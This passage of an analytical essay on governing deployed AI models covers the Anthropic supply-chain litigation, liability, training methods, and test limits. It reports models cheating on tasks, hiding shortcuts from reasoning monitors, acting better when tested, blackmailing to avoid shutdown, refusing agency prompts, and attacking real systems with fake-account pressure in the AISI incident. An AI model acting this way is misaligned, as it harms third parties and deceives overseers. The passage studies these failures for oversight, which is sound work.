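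Under the second law, which is broader, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2-1 majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic had answered that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

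The majority had some experience to support its view. Restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The California order describes a 2025 case in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests malice.

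The main legal question was whether manipulation has to be malicious. The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good reasons or bad. All developers manipulate their models under that definition, since they arrange what a model does by training it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the neighboring words point to subversive acts carried out by deception. She also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Frazier's *Why Anthropic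 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words suggest a different purpose.

The two courts didn't disagree about whether Anthropic can interfere with a deployed copy of Claude. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Its majority focused on the next version of the model, holding that a supplier's power over it can count as a supply chain risk whatever the supplier's motives. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition describes the same shift in the government's case, from the power to interfere with a deployed model to the power to modify each version before deployment.

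Both positions describe the technology correctly. Anthropic can't change the copy the department already has, but the department will fall behind if it never accepts a new one. The department can test each new version and refuse it, and Lin noted that the government's record never discussed why such tests would be inadequate. Tests might be inadequate because they can miss a deliberately hidden backdoor, as experiments with poisoned training data have shown, but that is true of any supplier's model. A defender of the government would reply that a supplier's stated intentions matter too. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

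Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the appeals ruling may not last.

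The hospital has less control over its model than the Pentagon had over Claude Gov:

| Power | Claude Gov on the department's systems | The hospital's rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the running model | Nobody at Anthropic can | The provider can |
| Shut it down | The department | The provider or the hospital |
| Refuse a new version | The department, after testing | The hospital, until the old version retires |
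| Decide how the next version behaves | Anthropic | The provider |

The hospital has to trust its provider not to update the model without notice, whereas the Pentagon had a copy that Anthropic couldn't change. Neither customer controls what is listed in the last row, and the hospital has far less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

### When somebody withdraws a model

A government can force a provider to withdraw a model that its customers depend on. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic still had the weights during those 19 days. But a deployer that had built its assistant on either model would have had to quickly approve a replacement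 and switch to it, because of a decision that neither it nor Anthropic had made.

Governments have gone further with smaller systems. In 2021, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Possessing the models did not give the company the right to keep them.

More often, the provider withdraws a model for its own reasons. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people complained, some of whom were attached to its warm manner. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Those users had spent months getting used to how it responded, and they had no copy of the model to keep. OpenAI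 was still selling software developers direct access to the same behavior.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, even after retiring them, for at least as long as the company exists. Somebody could then study an old model or even bring it back, but the promise gives the hospital no right to use the model it approved. In Honoré's framework, the provider sets the term of the hospital's interest, meaning how long it lasts.

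### Who pays for the harm

The sixth premise also requires the owner to answer for the results. If a draft tells a patient to double a dose, the nurse misses the error, and the patient ends up in intensive care, the hospital may be liable for the nurse's mistake under ordinary negligence law. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive will also make it easier to hold the provider responsible. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

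The 1985 directive gave manufacturers a defense if the defect probably didn't exist when they first put the product into circulation. That made sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer doesn't change after selling it. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and it removes this defense when the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control. This includes software updates and the failure to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorizes the change, or if it can supply updates.

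Liability for a model's behavior roughly follows the right to manage the model. If a provider launches a model in January 2027 and a June update makes it careless about doses, the provider can't defend itself by showing that the January version was fine. If the provider publishes a fix for a downloaded model and a hospital never installs it, the provider has a better defense, because installing the fix was up to the hospital.

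Liability can also fall on several parties at once. A hospital that builds an assistant from a model, a prompt and some tools might count as the assistant's manufacturer, and the provider as the maker of a component. The patient could then claim the full amount from either. A contractor that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer. Fine-tuning through the provider's own service is a difficult case, because the provider allowed it but may not have known that the training examples followed an outdated dosing guideline.

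Courts will also have to decide whether bad advice in a draft is a defect. Under the directive, information itself is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. A provider could argue that a sentence about a dose is also just information. The patient's lawyer would reply that the defect is in the software, which will keep producing such sentences until someone changes it.

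The hospital can prepare for this by writing more than one name under "owner". If it downloads and runs the model itself, its own staff could fill nearly every role, so the sixth premise is close to true. If it rents the model, the register should list who controls the weights, the serving software, the prompt and the training examples. The contract should specify how much notice the provider gives before changing or retiring the model, and who pays if an update injures a patient. The head of patient services can still answer for the decision to keep using the assistant, because the hospital controls that decision.

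## How developers set behavior, and where it departs from the setting

The asset view's seventh premise is that somebody can set a model's behavior to a specification, as a hospital administrator can turn on encryption for the records database. Developers have several ways to change what a language model does, and some have large effects, but few are as dependable as an encryption setting. So even if a hospital and its provider agree on who may change the assistant, nobody may be able to make it do quite what the hospital wants.

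### Control and influence

Controlling a system means bringing it to a chosen state and holding it there. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature and runs the heating until the room reaches 20. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on again. Influencing a system only makes some states more likely. A sign asking people to keep the window shut makes the room warmer on average, but it can't hold the room at 20 degrees.

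A change to the assistant influences its behavior if it lowers the probability, averaged over the inbox, that a draft breaks a rule, such as the rule against dose advice. The change controls behavior if it keeps that probability below a stated limit in every context the assistant may encounter, and still does so a month later. The limit can be above zero, since disks and locks also fail occasionally.

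An instruction can strongly influence a model's behavior and still fall well short of controlling it. Suppose a new instruction cuts the share of medication drafts that contain dose advice from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. A hospital that gets 300 medication messages a day would still have about 110 drafts a year with dose advice for its nurses to catch.

Developers have six main means of setting behavior. In the table, w is the weights, c the context and y the output, as before.

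| Means | What it changes | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Nothing directly | That the people who train and test the model share a target |
| Training by reward | w | At best, a higher score on whatever the scorer measures |
| System prompt | c | That the instruction is in front of the model |
| Steering along an internal direction | Numbers the model computes on the way to y | The size of one internal reading |
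| Removing training data | w, before training starts | That the model didn't train on the material the filter caught |
| Permissions outside the model | What y can do | That a blocked action doesn't happen, if the software works |

Only the guarantee in the last row covers what the assistant does. The others cover something closely related, such as a score or the wording of an instruction.

### How much developers can change

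The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on December 1, 2026. For the cheating test, Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks and measured how often each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating could mean tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. One agent, which had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

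In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Rates also differed a lot between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. The Google gap is too large to be noise, but the Anthropic gap is less certain because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

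These rates are good evidence that cheating isn't just a fixed by-product of building a capable model. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded from its own tests in July that cheating depends largely on developers' training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on capability.

Google presumably didn't choose 62.8 percent, though. To demonstrate control, a developer would have to announce a rate in advance, achieve it, and maintain it on new tasks. Gray Swan's comparison can't show that anyone has done this, because it covers only finished models. It also gives no sign that a single setting controls good conduct. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

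Developers are also working out which stage of training matters most. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, they usually train it on sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then by reward. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies SFT as a "high leverage place to intervene" on Gemini's safety and behavior. When the paper was written, intervening at that stage was still only a plan.

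### A specification that relies on judgment

Developers need a written target before they can train a model toward it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. If the hospital built its assistant on an OpenAI model, its instruction never to diagnose should outrank a patient's request for a diagnosis.

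An IT department works similarly, setting rules for the whole organization and letting each team adjust what is left. But on October 29, 2026, OpenAI retired much of the Spec's detailed style guidance and reorganized the rest around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and caring. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

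The Spec works poorly as a configuration file. In a configuration file, each line takes one of a known set of values, and a missing line has a documented default. The Spec's term "care" has no list of permitted values, and two experienced nurses could disagree about whether a draft shows it. Editing the Spec also doesn't reconfigure the models already in service. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the update and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

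There is still a good case for letting an assistant use judgment. Suppose the hospital's instructions say to keep replies brief and leave every dose question to a nurse. At two in the morning, a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed some heart tablets. An assistant that strictly followed the instructions might draft "A nurse will answer your medication question on the next working day." Anyone at the hospital would want it to tell the parent to call for emergency help. The digital team can add a rule for swallowed tablets, but it won't anticipate every such message.

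Relying on a model's judgment makes its behavior less predictable than giving it rules. A reviewer can read a rule and see where it will fail, but finding out where a model's judgment fails takes many difficult test cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in practice to the old one but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. This flaw is more serious in a document built on judgment than in a list of rules, because the examples are the closest the document comes to specifying exact behavior.

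The Spec works better as a professional code, like one that tells doctors what to aim for and leaves them to apply it. Each version has a date, so a hospital can still record in its register which one the provider was working toward. If the drafts change in a way that contradicts that version, the hospital has grounds to report a fault, but the provider probably intended any change the Spec allows.

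### Training toward a score

In training by reward, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a scorer rates each one. The scorer may be a person, a program or another model. Training then makes the answers that beat the average more probable and the others less so. For an answer y with reward R(y), when the group's average is R̄, a simple version changes the weights in proportion to

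(R(y) − R̄) × ∇ log p(y | w, s, c)

The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more probable. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first answer gets an upward push of 0.75 and each of the others gets a downward push of 0.25. The developer's wishes affect this calculation only through the score.

In April 2025, OpenAI learned how much a model's behavior depends on the scores used to train it. It updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company had added a reward that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later explained that this had weakened another reward that limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI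 had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update.

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update three days after releasing it. It had full control over this step because it had kept the earlier weights, knew roughly how that version behaved, and could restore it for everyone. But it had no separate setting for reducing flattery, so it had to restore the whole earlier version and lose any improvements in the update.

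A worse problem arises when the score improves and the behavior doesn't. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of collecting the reward without doing the task properly. The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

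If the 26 percent increase is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The model still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but it used far fewer words about them. Anyone who tracked those words would have thought the model was improving a lot when it was getting worse.

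To illustrate the penalty's effect with invented numbers, suppose honest work passes a task 40 percent of the time and a shortcut passes 90 percent of the time. A pass earns 1 point, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning subtracts 0.6.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
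| Takes a shortcut silently | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The penalty for mentioning shortcuts makes honest work score higher than an open shortcut. But unmentioned shortcuts now score highest, and even a penalty ten times as large wouldn't affect them. Mentions were a good proxy for shortcuts only while the model had no reason to leave shortcuts unmentioned. Similarly, a thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor can hold its reading at 20 degrees while the room is freezing.

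Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cited the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who doesn't penalize the reasoning can at least keep using it to look for shortcuts.

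*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper on OpenAI's reasoning models, reports that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating by reading that model's reasoning, and that this could work far better than monitoring only its actions. It also reports that, under light optimization, building such a monitor into the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents. No one has established how much optimization is too much for a given model.

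A model's reasoning can stop matching its behavior even when nobody penalizes what the reasoning says. Sid Black and colleagues at AISI, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), trained open models on programming tasks that they could cheat on. Some runs included a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities, which developers use to keep training from damaging a model. In those runs, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt, possibly because the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning too, so the trained model could keep it without penalty and change only the answer.

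### Instructions in the prompt

The hospital itself controls the system prompt, which can greatly change a model's behavior. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and 8.5 percent under the strictest version, which listed forbidden conduct and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

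Eight models still cheated under the strictest version, and the cheating shifted from looking up answers toward probing the test's own equipment. Four models cheated more than before. These increases are the weakest part of the evidence, because the study's 1,518 runs included only one attempt at each combination of model, exercise and instruction. A few unlucky runs could make it look as if the warning had backfired for a model.

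*Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's tests, reports a similar reversal. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, an instruction against cheating cut Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6 percent) than without it (24.0 percent). On impossible coding problems, the instruction lowered both models' rates. So a hospital that finds an instruction effective for one model and one task can't assume it will work for another model or task.

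Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason instructions fail. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about actions the rules prohibited and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview also recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. A model can understand an instruction correctly and still break it because of its tendency to finish the task.

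A prompt also can't name shortcuts its writer hasn't thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. It then varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to test whether instructions also prevent shortcuts they don't mention.

Other text in the context can undo the effect of the instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected.

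The effect also lasted when Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Nothing in these agents pushed the cheating rate back down after a bad example.

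The hospital's assistant has no teammates, but it does read earlier messages in a conversation. If a nurse once let a reply with dose advice through, that reply will be in the context when the patient writes again. Vaid didn't study medical drafts, so the digital team would have to test this by inserting one bad earlier reply into each of 200 test conversations and counting how many new drafts follow its example.

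### Steering from inside

An engineer who has the weights can intervene between the prompt and the answer. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, built directions inside two small open models for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. They used the same kind of subtraction as the monitor described earlier, comparing a model's average activations when it shows a trait with those when it doesn't. The result is a persona vector, v. To suppress the trait, they subtracted some of the vector from the activations h at each step of writing:

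h′ = h − αv

A larger α suppresses the trait more, but strong steering also made the models worse at general-knowledge questions. The researchers had more success when they added the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning on bad examples, then removed it for normal use. With the vector added, the weights didn't have to change as much in that direction to fit the examples. The models picked up less of the trait and kept more of their general ability.

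Steering can give an engineer exact control of one number. If v has length 1, the model's reading for the trait is h · v. When that reading is 5 and the engineer wants 2, subtracting 3v makes it 2, and the software can repeat this for every token. Steering doesn't give the same control over the draft, because the rest of the model's calculation also uses thousands of other numbers, and v is only an average difference between two sets of replies. A sycophancy reading of zero, for example, doesn't ensure that the assistant will correct a patient who is wrong about antibiotics.

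Steering comes closer than the other methods to a control that an operator can adjust at any time without retraining. A hospital that rents its model can use steering only if the provider offers it as a setting. A hospital that runs its own model could use it directly, but would need to test the model again for each value of α.

### Leaving things out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a behavior by never teaching it. Moonshot took this approach to cyberattacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's failure rate on the hacking test doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. That might slow down an impatient attacker, but the model still succeeds about four times out of five.

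This is probably because most of the skill comes from elsewhere. A model that understands programming and computer networks can work out much of what the missing documents would have taught it, and Moonshot's customers want those abilities. Users can also paste removed material into the prompt. The method is most attractive for models with public weights, because a user can fairly cheaply train a model to stop refusing, but somebody has to supply missing knowledge to restore it.

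Removal is also slow to adjust. If Moonshot decides it took out too much or too little, it has to do more training and release new weights. Removal is even less useful to the hospital. The digital team could leave every reply about doses out of its 1,000 fine-tuning examples, but the provider's original training will have included plenty of medical material, so the assistant could still recommend a dose.

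### Permissions, and tests with the wrong connection

Permission limits, such as giving the assistant no means of sending messages, don't depend on what the model tends to do. They are also ordinary infrastructure, so the IT department can list, baseline and monitor them, but they can have ordinary infrastructure faults.

Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9, 2026. It had been testing Claude models on cybersecurity tasks and had told them that they were in a simulation. But a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and the models broke into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) attributes part of the blame to the models because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, although it found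 no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Neither the fault nor the disposition would have caused the harm alone. For a single run,

P(real system affected) = P(connection open) × P(model goes through | connection open)

A low rate of bad behavior is a weak backup for a permission that has failed unnoticed, because a misconfiguration usually stays in place for a whole batch of runs. If the chance that a connection is wrongly left open is 1 in 200, and the chance that the model then uses it is 1 in 10, the chance of both in a given run is 1 in 2,000, which seems tolerable. But if the connection stays open for 500 runs and the model uses it in just 1 percent of them, the chance of at least one incident is above 99 percent.

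Ordinary software can do damage under the same conditions. If an engineer mistakenly points a test script at the live database, it will delete real records as readily as sample ones. But the script runs only the commands that somebody wrote, so the engineer can list the possible damage by reading it. A model, by contrast, chooses its next step based on what it finds. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak of information, and strengthened its safeguards.

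The ability to choose can also help, because a model might notice the error and stop. Suppose the hospital tests an assistant that can book and cancel appointments, tells it that all the patients are fictional, and accidentally connects it to the live calendar. A script would cancel the appointments on its list, but a cautious assistant might notice that a patient had confirmed a booking ten minutes earlier and ask staff whether the calendar was real. The hospital can't count on that, so before each trial someone should check, without relying on the assistant, that the live calendar rejects its requests. The hospital should also run some trials on a harmless copy of the calendar, include signs that the patients are real, and record how often the assistant stops.

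## What testing can show about behavior

Suppose the hospital runs its calendar trial 300 times, and each time the assistant stops to ask whether the patients are real. That record is evidence of compliance, but it supports a weaker statement than "complies", which is what the head of patient services would like to write in the register. The asset view's eighth premise is that somebody can check compliance this way, and that a pass today is good evidence about next week.

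### The rule of three

Let p be the true rate at which the assistant fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them turn up no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one that solves

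(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent, and 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1 percent. For a provider that serves ten million requests a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures a day.

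| Clean tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures allowed at 300 messages a day | Failures allowed at ten million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day | 100,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a week | 10,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 11 a year | 1,000 a day |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 in 90 years | 1 a day |

These figures are upper limits on the failure rate. The true rate could be lower, even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to distinguish zero from 0.1 percent. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

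A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests to establish. Theorem, a company that develops AI for verifying software, describes the same problem in ordinary program testing, where the computing needed to find a bug grows in proportion to the bug's rarity. A clinician who spends a minute on each draft would need 500 hours to read 30,000 of them. That might be feasible once, but not after every edit to the system prompt.

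### When the tests don't resemble use

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the digital team writes 30 messages and generates 100 paraphrases of each, it has 3,000 tests. But if the assistant's failures depend on what the patient asks and hardly on the phrasing, these count as only about 30 independent tests, and the limit is closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble use. Suppose a share u of real messages is of some kind that the tests left out. Nothing is known about the failure rate on those messages, so in the worst case it is 100 percent, and the most the hospital can say about the overall rate R is

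R ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

With 3,000 clean tests and u at 2 percent, the limit is about 2.1 percent, or 21 times what the rule of three gave. More tests of the same kind barely help because they shrink only the first term, so even a billion clean tests would leave the limit at about 2 percent. The worst case is unlikely, and the hospital may have good reasons to expect the model to handle messages in Somali about as well as those in English. But those reasons come from outside the tests, and the way models' choices shift between writing tasks suggests caution.

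If the model behaves differently whenever it is being tested, none of the tests resembles real use, so u is 1. The limit is then 100 percent, however many tests the model has passed.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it by asking models to tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Given a random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline.

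Other researchers search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or ask the model afterwards what the task was for. Anthropic also looks inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from its automated behavioral audits, and a judge scores on a scale of 1 to 10 the model's awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect that awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

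Recognizing a test matters if it changes how a model acts, and studies from 2025 suggest that it often does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an employee to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 percent of the runs where its output described the situation as real and 6.5 percent of those where its output described it as a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found causal evidence that awareness of a test made two OpenAI models less likely to act covertly.

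Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the time in real use but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the tester measures a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the next version recognizes 99 percent, the measured rate falls to 0.01 percent, and the model looks ten times safer even though it behaves the same in real use.

To correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested, a tester needs to know how much that awareness changes its behavior. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes little information about the size or direction of the effect. A model that suspects its behavior is being tested may behave better, but one that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse, since it might reason that nobody can get hurt.

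### The AISI incident and its replays

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a hacking exercise in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access and without the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

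Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. That is 21 percent of those 43, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such conduct is in other contexts.

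Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether that belief explained the attack. In a long task, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the context doesn't overflow. The researchers edited the summary from just before the malicious submission, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another program made up the internet's responses, so that the model could do no harm. Separately, they asked the model direct questions from the same starting point.

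After about four edits, Mythos 5 correctly answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. So if the original attack came from a mistaken belief about who was real, correcting that belief wasn't enough to stop it.

Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That is worrying given how plain the instruction was, and with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

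Anyone who had tested Mythos 5 by interviewing it would have approved it. In the replays, Mythos 5 and five of the other six models attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, and it was clear in just three of the seven when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

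Reading the model's reasoning was of limited help. In runs where models attacked, they explicitly considered real-world harm only 11 to 57 percent of the time. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported "simulated", the conclusion that would allow the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

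Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning included an excuse for what it did.

### Why two zeros can differ

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also recorded the main reason each model gave when it didn't carry out an attack.

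| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
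| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail. Its score therefore partly reflects how hard the exercises were, and might be different with an easier target or a more capable successor. The rule of three can't distinguish the two zeros because it uses only the count.

GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is also hard to interpret because, in 89 percent of runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful on the real internet. Still, the attacks were outside its assigned task, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported before the full comparison that they were more frequent than with OpenAI's earlier models.

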